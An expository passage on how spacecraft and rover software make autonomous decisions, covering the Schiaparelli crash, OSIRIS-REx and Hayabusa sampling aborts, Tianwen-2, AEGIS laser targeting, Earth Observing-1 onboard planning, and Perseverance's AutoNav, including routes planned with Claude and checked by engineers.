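The rotation sensor measured how fast the lander was turning, and the software added up the readings to calculate the lander's orientation. As the parachute filled, the lander swung back and forth about two and a half times a second. The sensor reached the top of its range and raised a flag. While the flag was up, the software treated the lander as rotating steadily in one direction at the maximum measurable rate. The project's engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted about a second. By then the calculated orientation was wrong by 165 degrees, as if the lander were nearly upside down. If the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, the error would have been two or three degrees, and Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded.

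The radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis. To get the altitude, the software multiplied this distance, d, by the cosine of the tilt, θ:

h = d cos θ

When a lander hangs straight down, cos θ is 1 and the altitude equals the distance. At a tilt of 165 degrees, cos θ is −0.966, so a distance of 4,000 metres gives an altitude of about −3,860 metres. That was below the limit for releasing the parachute, so the software released it.

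The negative altitude also stopped the engines, because the software was to shut them down once the lander's energy fell below a set limit. Per kilogram, that energy is gh + v²/2, where h is the altitude, v is the speed and g is 3.7 m/s² on Mars. At an altitude of −3,700 metres and an assumed speed of 70 metres per second, the energy is about −11,000 joules, whereas a lander in flight always has a positive value. The engines fired for three seconds instead of 30. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) reports that the software then switched on the equipment for surface operations while the lander was still falling.

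Several simple checks would have exposed the error. An altitude cannot be negative, and it cannot change from 3.7 km to a negative value in one second. An upside-down lander could not have received radar echoes from the ground, so the echoes contradicted the calculated orientation. The inquiry board believed a landing might still have been possible if the software had used the radar to work out which way was down.

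The software compared the radar with the motion sensors and correctly found that they disagreed. But the designers had considered only one explanation, a faulty radar. Because the lander needed radar to land, they had programmed the software to accept the radar data after five seconds anyway. The software then combined correct radar distances with a wrong estimate of the lander's orientation.

Mars Polar Lander had the opposite rule. After certain disagreements, its software would have continued without the radar, although JPL's board thought the lander was extremely unlikely to land successfully that way. The designers of both landers had decided in advance which instrument to distrust, as Hitomi's designers had when they let its software reject correct star tracker readings. A third measurement could have shown which of the two instruments was wrong, and Schiaparelli had several available,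 including acceleration and the time since entry.

Simulations had made the swinging look unlikely. The project's parachute model left out rapid changes in the canopy's area at supersonic speed, and the inquiry found that these changes alone could explain the motion. NASA's model of the same parachute produced many cases beyond the sensor's range. Running a simulation thousands of times with varied inputs does not help if every run contains the same wrong model. In the report's words, a "mistake in any of the sub-models can ruin everything". Perseverance's simulated landings carried the same risk, and Johnson's team used its helicopter flights partly to check the models against real terrain and lighting.

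### OSIRIS-REx: a rule for backing away

NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft reached Bennu, an asteroid about 500 metres across, in 2018. It was to touch the surface for a few seconds, collect loose material and leave. The team had expected to find a safe area 25 metres in radius, which a simple guidance system using a laser altimeter could reach. Bennu turned out to be much rockier, and its largest hazard-free areas were at most 8 metres in radius, about a tenth of the expected area. The team chose one called Nightingale and switched to a more precise guidance method.

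That method, natural feature tracking, resembles terrain-relative navigation but uses three-dimensional models instead of a flat picture. *The Use of Digital Terrain Models for Natural Feature Tracking* describes how the team built the models by stereophotoclinometry, which derives the shape of the ground from its shading in many photographs. According to NASA, the spacecraft flew 620 metres above Nightingale to complete the catalogue of features.

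During the descent, the software used the models to render each feature as it should look from the spacecraft's expected position. It compared these renderings with the camera's images to correct its estimates of position and velocity. *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking* calls this the first use of such a system to guide a spacecraft to a planetary surface. The OSIRIS-REx mission's *TAG Captured by NavCam 2* combines 189 of the camera's images from the descent into a film.

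The team also made a hazard map of boulder heights and crater depths, with safe ground in green and unsafe ground in yellow or red. The software predicted the point of contact and checked it on the map. If the point was green, the descent continued. According to the OSIRIS-REx mission's *Natural Feature Tracking*, if the point was yellow or red, the spacecraft would fire its thrusters and back away, a maneuver engineers call a wave-off.

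The spacecraft would make any wave-off at a height of about five metres. Suppose it is at horizontal position x₀, moving sideways at speed u and descending at speed v from height h. Ignoring the asteroid's own motion, it will touch the ground at

x = x₀ + u × h/v

A spacecraft descending at ten centimetres per second takes 50 seconds to cover the last five metres, so a sideways speed of one centimetre per second moves the contact point by half a metre. Bennu was about 333 million km from Earth, so a warning and a reply would have taken 37 minutes.

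The mission team, not the software, decided what counted as unsafe. *Contact with Bennu! Flight Performance Versus Prediction of OSIRIS-REx TAG Sample Collection* (2022) describes how the team combined the hazard map with the expected navigation errors to calculate the probability of a safe contact. They could check that probability before committing the spacecraft to a descent.

Engineers also rehearsed the descent at Bennu itself. The spacecraft went down to roughly 70 metres in April 2020 and to about 40 metres that August, backing away each time as planned. The second rehearsal included the manoeuvre to match the spacecraft's motion to the asteroid's rotation. Between the two rehearsals, engineers could study how well the software had recognised its landmarks.

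On 20 October 2020, OSIRIS-REx touched Bennu within a metre of its target. The onboard software predicted contact at a safe spot, so the wave-off rule, which aborts a descent towards a hazard, never had to stop a real one. The flight is good evidence that the navigation was accurate, but much weaker evidence that the rule would have caught an unsafe approach.

The sampling head unexpectedly sank about half a metre into material that offered almost no resistance, according to Tralie in *Watch now*. The hazard map recorded the shape of the surface but not its strength, so it could not have shown this danger. The spacecraft was safe because its thrusters fired a few seconds after contact, regardless of how the surface behaved. Mission scientists later concluded that the spacecraft would otherwise have kept sinking.

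The sampler had collected so much that stones wedged its flap open and material drifted out, so the team decided to pack the sample into the return capsule early. This took about 36 hours because the spacecraft stopped after each step, sent pictures and waited for approval. The light delay was the same as on the day of the touchdown, but the spacecraft could now pause safely, so people made the decisions.

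### Hayabusa: an abort that did not work

Fifteen years earlier, Japan's Hayabusa probe had shown that a spacecraft's software can call for a retreat that the spacecraft then fails to make. It reached the asteroid Itokawa in September 2005. By November two of its three reaction wheels had failed, so it relied partly on thrusters to control its orientation. JAXA planned for the probe to touch the surface briefly on 20 November, fire a small pellet into it and catch the fragments.

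During the final descent, Hayabusa's obstacle sensor detected something, so the software cancelled the sampling and prepared to climb away. But another rule allowed the climb only if the probe's orientation was within certain limits, and it was not. Hayabusa kept descending, bounced gently and came to rest on Itokawa for about half an hour. It did not fire the pellet because the software had already cancelled the sampling.

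Controllers were about 16 minutes away by radio and could not tell what had happened, and they eventually ordered Hayabusa to leave. JAXA first announced that the probe had not landed, then corrected this three days later after studying recorded data.

Each of the two rules made sense separately. Thrusters that fire while a probe is tilted can push it sideways into the ground, so a check on orientation is reasonable. But together the rules left Hayabusa neither sampling nor escaping. OSIRIS-REx's rehearsals were valuable partly because they tested the retreat as well as the approach.

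Hayabusa survived and touched Itokawa again on 26 November. The pellet probably did not fire then either, but dust had entered the container, and the capsule brought back more than 1,500 grains in 2010.

### Tianwen-2 at Kamoʻoalewa

On 5 December 2026, China became the third country to collect a sample from an asteroid, according to *China collects asteroid sample from 2016 HO3 Kamo’oalewa* (Whitt, 2026). Its Tianwen-2 probe had arrived in July at Kamoʻoalewa, the smallest body any mission has sampled.

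Kamoʻoalewa accompanies Earth around the Sun and stays within about 38 million km, so a signal takes at most about two minutes each way, which is still too long for live steering. Telescopes had shown that the asteroid rotates about once every 28 minutes, so its surface turns by about 50 degrees during a four-minute round trip.

China's Tianwen-2 probe began its final approach 30 metres up, where its software matched the asteroid's rotation and lined up with the sampling site. It then descended vertically and made contact at 11:59 a.m. Beijing time (李, 2026, *China's Tianwen-2 probe conducts first asteroid sampling*). A device with brushes and jets of gas gathered the material, and the probe lifted off again. China's space agency, CNSA, said video from an onboard camera confirmed the collection.

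The team had prepared with ground simulations and test descents to different altitudes. *China Asteroid Explorer Snags Samples* (David, 2026) quotes Chinese state television on a strategy of "making decisions as the operation unfolded". This probably refers to decisions between descents, since the last 30 metres were automatic. 李 gives no conditions for breaking off the approach, so it is hard to compare Tianwen-2's delegated authority with that of OSIRIS-REx. If it can keep the spacecraft safe, CNSA plans to do more sampling before the probe leaves in April 2027. It expects the capsule to reach Earth by the end of that year.

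### With and without a way back

The OSIRIS-REx team could write a rule that stopped the descent in doubtful cases, because a needless wave-off would have done less harm than a bad touchdown. Backing away from safe ground would have lost the mission time and one of its chances to sample, while touching down on a boulder could have lost NASA the spacecraft. Designers of a Mars landing rarely have such a cautious option. Mars Polar Lander could tip over if its engines stopped too late and would crash if they stopped too early, so its touchdown rule had to avoid both errors.

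The two designs also give people different chances to correct their mistakes. The Bennu team could set a condition, watch the spacecraft apply it in a partial descent, and change it before the next one. A Mars lander cannot rehearse this way because it cannot return to orbit partway through its descent. Mars Polar Lander's controllers made their last course correction six and a half hours before entry. After that, the outcome depended on earlier decisions. Some of these, such as how long the software should keep a signal from a leg, had not been recognised as decisions at the time.

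People also keep much of the responsibility with the wave-off, because it covers only the dangers they have thought to measure. The map of Bennu, for example, did not show how soft the surface was. A spacecraft with a wave-off rule also needs a way to retreat that works in the conditions that trigger the rule, and Hayabusa did not have one.

A lander that cannot turn back can still have a riskier way of landing as a backup. Perseverance could have landed without the position fix from its camera, at a higher risk from the terrain. JPL's board criticised Mars Polar Lander because most stages of its descent had only one trigger for the next stage, with no backup. The Schiaparelli inquiry asked for software that would attempt a landing with whatever reliable measurements remained. Such backups have to start without approval from Earth, so engineers must test them as thoroughly as the main sequence,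 even though a successful landing may never use them.

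## Choosing what to observe: AEGIS on Mars and self-tasking satellites

Choosing what to observe is one of the safer decisions to delegate to software, because a rover that measures an uninteresting rock wastes only a few minutes and some battery charge. NASA has delegated this choice on several Mars rovers and on a satellite that planned its own observations for more than a dozen years. The rovers use AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science), which JPL first used operationally in 2010 to aim a camera on the Opportunity rover. Scientists have used it routinely on Curiosity since May 2016 and on Perseverance since May 2022.

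### The idle hours after a drive

Curiosity's ChemCam instrument fires a laser at rocks up to seven metres away. Each pulse turns a spot less than a millimetre across into glowing gas, and the spectrum of the glow shows which elements the rock contains. To aim at such a small spot, scientists need a picture taken from the rover's current position. After a drive, that picture reaches Earth only shortly before the next day's planning begins, so the rover can spend hours at a new location with spare daylight and power while nobody can aim the laser.

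Before AEGIS, the team sometimes filled this time with "blind" shots, firing the laser at a preset angle and measuring whatever was there. "Half the time it would just hit soil," says Raymond Francis, the lead system engineer for AEGIS on Curiosity, in JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017).

### From a picture to a laser shot

After a drive, a rover using AEGIS takes a stereo picture with its navigation cameras. A program named Rockster searches the picture for sharp edges, then groups the edge fragments and fills the gaps to form closed outlines. Each outline is a candidate target. JPL wrote Rockster to find loose rocks on sand or gravel, but it also finds many other kinds of target, according to *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018).

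AEGIS then measures the brightness, size, shape and orientation of each candidate from the pixels inside its outline, and uses the stereo picture to estimate its distance. It discards any candidate that ChemCam could not measure properly, such as one beyond the laser's range. It ranks the others by how closely they match an ideal set of values. Scientists choose those values and the limits for discarding candidates before the drive. These values and limits, along with the settings for finding outlines, make up a "scene profile", which the team can change for every run.

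Suppose the scientists want bright outcrop, which is bedrock exposed at the surface. They set an ideal brightness of 0.80, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an ideal width of 20 centimetres. The software could then give each candidate a penalty:

P = 3 × |b − 0.80| + |w − 20| / 20

Here b is the brightness and w is the width in centimetres. The system selects the target with the lowest penalty. The formula and all the values below are invented for illustration.

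| Candidate | Width | Brightness | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 cm | 0.75 | 4 m | Penalty 0.40, first |
| B | 20 cm | 0.45 | 3 m | Penalty 1.05, third |
| C | 14 cm | 0.70 | 5 m | Penalty 0.60, second |
| D | 30 cm | 0.80 | 9 m | Rejected, out of range |
| E | 4 cm | 0.85 | 3.5 m | Rejected, too small |

If the scientists wanted dark rock instead and changed the ideal brightness to 0.40, B would win with a penalty of 0.15, and A would drop to last of the three with 1.30. The choice of rock therefore depends heavily on what people wrote in the profile, even when the software and the view stay the same.

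Finally, AEGIS marks the position of the chosen target, and ChemCam turns towards it and fires its laser at a small grid of points. On 14 July 2016, Curiosity drove 13 metres with AEGIS set to look for bright outcrop. According to JPL, ChemCam had measured nine points on a matching rock less than half an hour after the rover took the navigation picture. The image analysis takes between two and a half and seven and a half minutes on the rover's 133 MHz processor, depending mostly on the number of candidate targets.

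The outlines are not always right. Government Executive (2017) reported that the software could count a rock's shadow as part of the rock, which would make the rock seem darker than it is and shift the aim towards the shadow.

### Correcting the aim at a target people chose

In AEGIS's second mode, people choose the target and the software corrects only the pointing. The mast that carries ChemCam typically has a pointing error of about two milliradians, because of slack in the motors, temperature changes and the rover settling on the ground. At a distance of three metres, that moves the laser spot by about six millimetres. Some of the most informative features on Curiosity's route are mineral veins less than five millimetres wide, so the laser can miss one completely.

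AEGIS can correct errors in ChemCam's aim by taking a close-up through the instrument's own telescope, finding the outline of the vein and adjusting the aim before the laser fires. This takes about 95 seconds. The team calls it "pointing insurance", because if the laser misses a vein, trying again takes another day, and the chance is lost if the rover is about to drive away. Francis and Estlin reported in March 2018 that the correction had improved the aim every time, but the team had not used it often. Only two of the 54 uses of AEGIS in the first year were for this purpose.

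### Where the laser may not point

ChemCam's telescope can focus sunlight onto its own parts and damage them, and its laser can damage the rover. AEGIS therefore rules out any target too close to the Sun's direction and any target on or near the rover.

Perseverance carries a similar instrument, SuperCam, whose laser typically fires 300 times at each target. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes two layers of protection. AEGIS first checks each candidate against the Sun's position and a model of the rover, using the actual positions of the suspension and robotic arm. The rover's ordinary flight software then checks every command, whether AEGIS or people chose the target, and blocks any that would point SuperCam at the Sun or fire the laser at the rover. Blocking a command protects the hardware but loses the observation, so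 AEGIS checks first. No AEGIS command on Perseverance has yet triggered the second layer.

The software also cancels the observation if the wheels or the arm have moved since AEGIS selected the target, because the arm might now be in front of a rock that was safe to shoot at before.

Operators decide when AEGIS runs and where the camera points for its first picture. They usually include AEGIS in plans with a drive, but leave it out if energy is very limited or another activity needs the time. AEGIS cannot extend its time slot or drive to a better rock.

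The team gave AEGIS this authority in stages. JPL installed it on Curiosity in October 2015, and in the first trials it only processed images and selected targets. In later trials it pointed ChemCam and finally fired the laser. The trials ended in February 2016, three months before scientists began using AEGIS routinely. According to NASA, Perseverance's team also started with pictures only and allowed the laser after adjusting the settings.

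### What the first year showed

*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (*Science Robotics*, 2017) reported the main results. Over 2.5 km of driving into unexplored terrain, AEGIS selected the most desired material more than 93 per cent of the time. The team expected about 24 per cent without intelligent targeting.

Yirka (2017) reports in *Software on Mars rover allows it to pick research targets autonomously* that the desired material was outcrop. A success therefore meant that the laser hit the kind of rock scientists had asked for, whether or not its chemistry proved interesting. The 24 per cent is the expected rate for blind shots, and the rover did not fire one at every stop for comparison. But the gap between the two rates is so wide that a moderate error in that estimate would make little difference.

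The figures were slightly lower over a longer period. According to JPL, AEGIS hit the preferred material more than 86 per cent of the time in roughly its first four years, compared with less than 20 per cent for blind shots. It hit rock of any kind more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with less than 40 per cent for blind shots. Blind shots also hit the preferred material less often than before, so the terrain probably contained less of it.

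The effect on the amount of data is harder to measure. Yirka reports a rise from 256 to 327 targets a day, but these figures must be for laser shots, since ChemCam cannot measure hundreds of targets in a day. JPL now gives a rise from 255 to 311 shots per Martian day, which it calls a 25 per cent increase, though it works out at 22 per cent.

Both are before-and-after comparisons, so they could include the effects of other changes in the rover's schedule. A rough calculation suggests that AEGIS accounts for most of the rise. It selected targets about 52 times in 11 months, or about 325 Martian days. If each target received 300 shots, as on Perseverance, that adds 48 shots a day, compared with a reported increase of 56 or 71.

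### Half the targets on a long drive

JPL reports that AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance by 11 May 2026. Perseverance's total was 170 in September 2024, so AEGIS has steadily selected about six targets a month on that rover since 2022.

AEGIS's share of target selection depends on how much the rover drives. During one 83-day campaign, Perseverance drove 2.44 km between sites called Bunsen Peak and Bright Angel. The team included AEGIS in 45 of the 48 plans it sent. SuperCam measured 112 targets with its laser, of which people selected 56 and AEGIS selected 56. In 12 of the plans, AEGIS selected every target.

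On Curiosity, AEGIS had mostly added measurements in time that would otherwise have been wasted. On this drive, it also made up for measurements that people no longer had time to plan because driving took up so much of the day. AEGIS chose half of the targets, although no one had given it wider authority.

Francis and colleagues also report that Perseverance's usual profile favours light-coloured outcrop, and that AEGIS often selects a loose rock if there is none. Where the rocks are few, small, dark or in shadow, it sometimes selects a patch of pale soil between them. These soil measurements are not wasted, because the scientists occasionally want them.

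In a few cases, AEGIS has selected nothing. One drive ended on a slope with the navigation camera facing west and tilted up far enough to capture the Sun. The software found very few candidates and rejected them all because it could not estimate their distances reliably. SuperCam did not fire, and the team aimed the first picture away from the west for the rest of that campaign.

The measurements can help people decide where to send the rover next. At one stop, measurements of targets chosen by AEGIS showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the Perseverance team was looking for, so the rover moved on without taking the time to collect a sample.

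### A satellite that revised its own plan

NASA launched the Earth Observing-1 satellite in 2000 into an orbit 705 km high, where radio delay is negligible. But the satellite could communicate with the ground only five to eight times a day, for about ten minutes each time. Its operators normally chose what to photograph one to two weeks ahead, so a flood might recede or an eruption end before the satellite photographed it.

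JPL's Autonomous Sciencecraft software analysed pictures on board and could respond within hours by changing the observation plan and carrying out the new one. If a picture of Mount Etna showed fresh lava, for instance, the software could send it to Earth and schedule another look on a later pass. If the picture showed nothing new, the software could skip sending it and photograph a different target.

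**Classifying the picture.** The satellite's Hyperion camera recorded about 220 wavelength bands, but the onboard processor could handle only 12, six of which went to detecting cloud. Most of the classifiers compared the brightness of each pixel in a few bands with fixed thresholds. The lava classifier looked for pixels that were bright in the infrared and compared their number with the count in an earlier picture. For a freezing lake, the software calculated

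R = ice pixels / (ice pixels + water pixels)

For example, 700 ice pixels and 300 water pixels would give an R of 0.7. A large enough change in R counts as an event. Scientists wrote the first classifiers by hand. The team later added a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples how to separate categories, and it performed at least as well as the hand-written classifiers.

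Ground tests showed that cloud or heavy smoke could make the flood classifier fail, according to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*.

The Remote Agent's planner on Deep Space 1 had built each plan as a single batch. CASPER, the planner on Earth Observing-1, kept one plan going and repaired it whenever something changed. Suppose CASPER adds a second picture of Etna that overlaps with another observation, and the two together need more power than is available. CASPER detects the conflict and tries a repair, such as moving or deleting one of the observations. That repair may cause a different conflict, so CASPER keeps making repairs until no conflicts are left.

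A detailed plan for a full week would have taken about 224 megabytes of memory, and CASPER could use only 32. It therefore planned about six hours ahead in detail and kept the rest of the week in outline (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005, *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*).

**Checking the commands.** As on Deep Space 1, an executive turned the plan into individual commands. Before it sent one, it checked that the relevant equipment was in the right state, that the command would not draw too much power and that the battery would keep a safe reserve. Below the executive, the satellite's ordinary flight software had its own fault protection. Chien and colleagues use two hazards to show how the layers overlapped:

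| Layer | Instrument left on too long | Instrument exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Check that each "on" command has an "off" command soon enough after it | Check where the satellite points while the instrument covers are open |
| Planner | Schedules "on" and "off" as a pair | Schedules turns only while the covers are closed |
| Executive | Switches the instrument off if it has been on too long | Blocks a turn if a cover is open |
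| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite into safe mode if a cover is open and it points near the Sun |

The four layers were not fully independent. Engineers generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's model of the satellite, so an error in that model could pass through both the planner and the executive. Wrong models were the most common cause of anomalies in flight. The executive also skipped several checks on time-critical commands because the satellite's status data did not always arrive fast enough. In those cases the flight software was the more dependable safeguard. It ran on the main computer, while the autonomy software ran on a second processor that managed the data recorder.

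### What operators kept

The software on Earth Observing-1 chose only among options that people had prepared. Ground operators calculated when the satellite would pass over each target and uploaded the times and pointing directions as a table. Any follow-up picture had to be in that table before the classifier ran. Scientists wanted more flexible instructions, such as to keep photographing a flood until it receded, but these were hard to provide. Predicted pass times could be off by a couple of seconds after two weeks, a significant error for a picture that takes eight seconds. People also kept control of orbital manoeuvres throughout the mission.

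The telemetry let engineers review the software's decisions afterwards. CASPER's status packets could hold only 248 bytes, so they recorded which conflict CASPER had worked on and how it had changed the plan, but not the alternatives. Engineers could replay the decisions on a test computer on the ground by giving it the same starting conditions. They could also download a longer log if the packets did not explain what had happened.

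JPL validated the system with 20 flight tests between January and May 2004, which tested each of four abilities five times: sending data to Earth, taking a picture, deciding which data to keep, and choosing a new target after analysing a picture. In the cloud tests, the software only simulated deleting a cloudy picture, so people could receive it and check the decision.

In flight, the cameras also received their start commands several seconds late. Ground tests had missed this error because the test computers had no real instruments attached and simulated the delay wrongly. The team corrected it by sending the commands earlier. By July 2005 the team had counted about 25 anomalies, four of which caused the loss of pictures. NASA also ran a newer version of Livingstone, the Remote Agent's diagnosis program, on the satellite.

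### Measuring the benefit

According to JPL, the satellite collected 97,350 megabytes of data on volcanoes, ice and floods, but the software needed to return only 837 megabytes. This 116-fold reduction is better understood as a saving in data than as an increase in the science returned per download, which is how JPL describes it. The satellite could report the same eruption with far less data, but scientists could not use a short summary to study something else in the picture.

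JPL also estimated that the software added $21.6 million a year in scientific value. JPL started with the $2.4 million a year that customers paid for eight pictures a day at $1,000 each, then assumed that the software made the science ten times as valuable. But nobody was paying for ten times as many pictures, so this is a weak basis for a dollar figure.

The savings in operating costs are more convincing. The annual cost fell from $3.6 million in the 2005 financial year to $1.6 million in 2006, and the mission manager attributed about half of the reduction to the software. When equipment faults disabled two ground stations that normally handled over half of the satellite's contacts, automated planning also let the team build new schedules within hours.

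The software had become the satellite's main operating system by January 2005 and ran until the mission ended in 2017. Over its lifetime it took more than 67,000 pictures and issued about three million commands, according to JPL's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*. Alerts from other satellites and ground instruments could also trigger observations. More than 35 per cent of the volcano pictures taken in response to these alerts showed active heat, over a hundred times the rate for a satellite sensor that was always on.

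### Looking ahead for cloud

Earth Observing-1 could identify a cloudy picture only after taking it. A newer JPL system, Dynamic Targeting, checks for clouds before the satellite takes the picture. JPL tested it in July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a commercial satellite the size of a briefcase.

The satellite has only one imager, so it tilted forward 40 to 50 degrees to photograph the ground about 500 km ahead. A program trained to recognise cloud analysed the picture while the satellite tilted back. The satellite then photographed the ground as it passed over, unless the program had found cloud and cancelled the picture. The process took 60 to 90 seconds, according to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025). At 7.5 km per second, the satellite covers 500 km in 67 seconds, so operators would have had about a minute to receive the picture, judge it and reply,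 and could have done so only with a ground station in view.

JPL says this was the first time an Earth-observing satellite had looked ahead, analysed the view with onboard AI and decided where to point. The broader idea predates the test. Steve Chien, who leads the project, had already told Aerospace America that Japan's GOSAT-2 was the only satellite publicly known to do this kind of targeting.

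Clouds block the view of optical satellites up to two-thirds of the time, so the potential gain from avoiding them is large. The announcement calls the ability proven but gives no count of clear pictures gained or of clear scenes wrongly skipped. JPL planned to look for storms next and then for wildfires and eruptions. Those tests are harder to score than cloud avoidance because the software has to find rare events.

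### Missing the unexpected

A ranking written before the drive can favour only features the team thought to include. A strange object that is small, dark or without clear edges may rank below an ordinary piece of pale bedrock.

The discoveries JPL lists seem to answer this worry. On Curiosity, one target AEGIS chose had the highest chlorine concentration ChemCam had ever measured, and another had unusual amounts of phosphorus, manganese and iron. Scientists followed up both finds. On Perseverance, SuperCam made its first detection of silica-rich material from an ancient hot-water system at a target AEGIS chose.

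But AEGIS had ranked these rocks by appearance, and the surprise was in their chemistry, which was unknown until the laser fired. The finds show that more measurements lead to more discoveries. They are much weaker evidence that the ranking can pick out something unusual, since a random choice among the nearby outcrops might have done as well.

The ranking also affects what the survey contains. Blind shots often hit soil, which Francis called useful though less interesting than rock. With a profile set for bright outcrop, AEGIS measures less soil and dark rock, so an estimate of an area's average composition based only on AEGIS targets would be biased. Scientists can reduce the bias through the targets they choose themselves. For example, if AEGIS has already measured one of three rock types at a site, they can concentrate on the other two.

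On the rovers, people can usually see what AEGIS passed over, because the navigation picture also goes to Earth. If they notice something odd, they can target it in the next plan. They have less chance to do this during a long drive, when the rover may leave the next day.

They have no such chance when a satellite deletes a picture. Earth Observing-1 also ran experimental software that looked for outliers, parts of a picture that differed from the rest, without any description of what to find. In rural Thailand it picked out buildings, which were unusual in that landscape but not a discovery. People would still have to sort the interesting outliers from the rest.

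A less demanding safeguard would be to keep a small random sample of the pictures the software rejects. JPL did something similar in the 2004 cloud tests when it sent down pictures the software would have deleted. In routine use, such a sample would let scientists estimate how often the software discards pictures they would have wanted.

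## Perseverance drives itself and follows a route planned by an AI model

Perseverance's own software chooses the path for most of the distance the rover covers, even though a badly chosen path can end a mission. That is a much more serious mistake than AEGIS picking a dull rock, which loses the rover a few minutes. In 2009, NASA's Spirit rover drove into a sand trap on Mars and never got out.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance also followed routes planned with Claude, an AI model from the company Anthropic. Headlines such as Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* blur what happened. Claude ran on Earth and had finished its work before the rover moved. It took over one of three jobs:

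| Job | Ordinary drive | 8 and 10 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the route | Human drivers | Claude, with some parts set or changed by human drivers |
| Checking the plan | Engineers and a simulation | Engineers and a simulation |
| Avoiding rocks on the way | Software on the rover | Software on the rover |

### From stereo pictures to a safe path

The drivers, whom NASA calls rover planners, mark out a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover's AutoNav system finds its own way from one to the next:

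1. The navigation cameras take a stereo pair of pictures, and the software works out the distance to the ground from the differences between them.
2. It adds the result to a height map, a grid with one height for each square.
3. It considers about 1,700 possible paths, typically within six metres of the rover, and ranks them by factors such as travel time and roughness.
4. Starting at the top of the ranking, it checks whether the rover could follow each path safely.
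5. The rover drives a short way along the chosen path while the cameras take new pictures, and the process repeats.

The fourth step takes by far the most computing time, and IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) compares the rover's processor to that of a late-1990s iMac. The software therefore limits its search. According to *MLNav* (2022), it stops once it has found at least one safe path and used up a set number of checks, even if a better path is further down the list.

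Older rovers used a simpler safety check. Their software treated the rover as a single point and enlarged every obstacle by the rover's radius, so it ruled out driving over rocks that could have passed safely between the wheels. The software often found no path where rocks covered 10 per cent of the ground, and in Jezero Crater they cover up to 15 to 20 per cent.

*Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes the replacement, known as ACE. Predicting exactly how six wheels on a jointed suspension will settle on rough ground takes too much computing for the rover, so ACE calculates the worst case. For each position along a path, it draws a box around everywhere each wheel might touch and finds the highest and lowest ground inside. With two extremes for each of the three wheels on one side, there are eight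 combinations. ACE uses these to work out the rover's steepest possible tilt and the lowest position its belly could reach, and it accepts the path only if both are within limits.

Leaving out tilt, the clearance under the belly is

c = b + w − r

where b is the height of the belly above the wheels' contact points, w is the height of the ground under the wheels, and r is the height of the tallest rock between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 60 cm, r is 40 cm, and w could be anything from −10 to +5 cm. The clearance is then between 10 and 25 cm. If the rover must keep 15 cm, ACE rejects the path, although the rover would probably have cleared the rock.

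Otsu and colleagues accept such false alarms, which usually force a detour, because nobody can repair a rover on Mars and a missed collision could end the mission. But the calculated worst case is only as reliable as the height map, which doesn't show how firm the ground is.

Earlier rovers had to stop and calculate before each short move. Perseverance has a second computer and a special chip for image processing, so on easy ground it can plan the next stretch of its route while driving. Masahiro Ono, who helped develop the software at JPL, told IEEE Spectrum that this made autonomous driving about ten times faster.

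Perseverance's crossing of a boulder field named Snowdrift Peak in the summer of 2023 shows how people and software divide the work. The straight route, including two stops for science, was 520 metres long, but the rover drove 759 metres. JPL attributes much of the extra distance to AutoNav steering around rocks that were not visible in the orbital pictures.

### Limits on a drive

AutoNav can detect large rocks and steep slopes near the rover but not sand, according to a NASA mission blog. Rover planners therefore mark sandy areas on the rover's map as keep-out zones. They can also draw keep-in zones, which AutoNav must not leave.

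The rover measures slip to detect sand that nobody marked. Visual odometry tracks features from one picture to the next to measure how far the rover has actually moved. If the wheels turn far enough to cover one metre but the rover moves only 40 cm, the slip is 60 per cent. When slip exceeds the limit in the plan, the software ends the drive and the rover waits for new instructions.

Wheel slip stopped many of Perseverance's drives early in September and October 2024, when the rover began climbing out of Jezero Crater. The slope was 15 to 20 degrees and looked like ground that rovers had crossed easily before, but it was so loose that drives kept ending early even after the team raised the slip limit, according to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Planners eventually got the rover up by driving it sideways and backwards towards firmer ground, where rocks were showing.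 At another site slip exceeded 94 per cent, so a metre of wheel travel moved the rover less than 6 cm, and the scientists gave up on reaching the bedrock there. People had misjudged the terrain, but because the slip limit stopped the drives, the team lost only driving time.

AutoNav's original tilt limit proved too strict. When Perseverance landed, AutoNav could not choose a path that tilted the rover by more than 16 degrees, a limit based on how a test rover had coped with pure sand dunes. This was enough for nearly all of the first three years, but from 20 March to 24 May 2024 Perseverance could not use AutoNav because the ground was too steep, too rocky or both. Engineers raised the limit after running simulations with varied conditions, and the rover has since attempted slopes of more than 20 degrees while driving itself.

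They made further changes in a software update that Perseverance began using in August 2025. The team had not finished testing the update, because engineers had taken motors from the test rover on Earth for a durability trial. The project sent it anyway but kept the untested features off until their tests were complete.

Visual odometry works 99.83 per cent of the time, but in late 2024 the rover reached a 75-metre stretch so bland that the software often had nothing to track. Failures there ended two drives. For the third, on 3 December, planners disabled the usual safety response to failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They relied on two things the software did not know. According to its design specifications, the rover can still free itself after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward, and the ground looked firm. Measurements returned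 to normal once the ground had more detail.

### Three-quarters or nine-tenths

On 11 October 2026, Perseverance's odometer reached 45.22 km, and the rover broke Opportunity's record for total distance driven on another world. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) reports that Perseverance had used AutoNav for more than 90 per cent of that distance, compared with about 5 per cent for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit.

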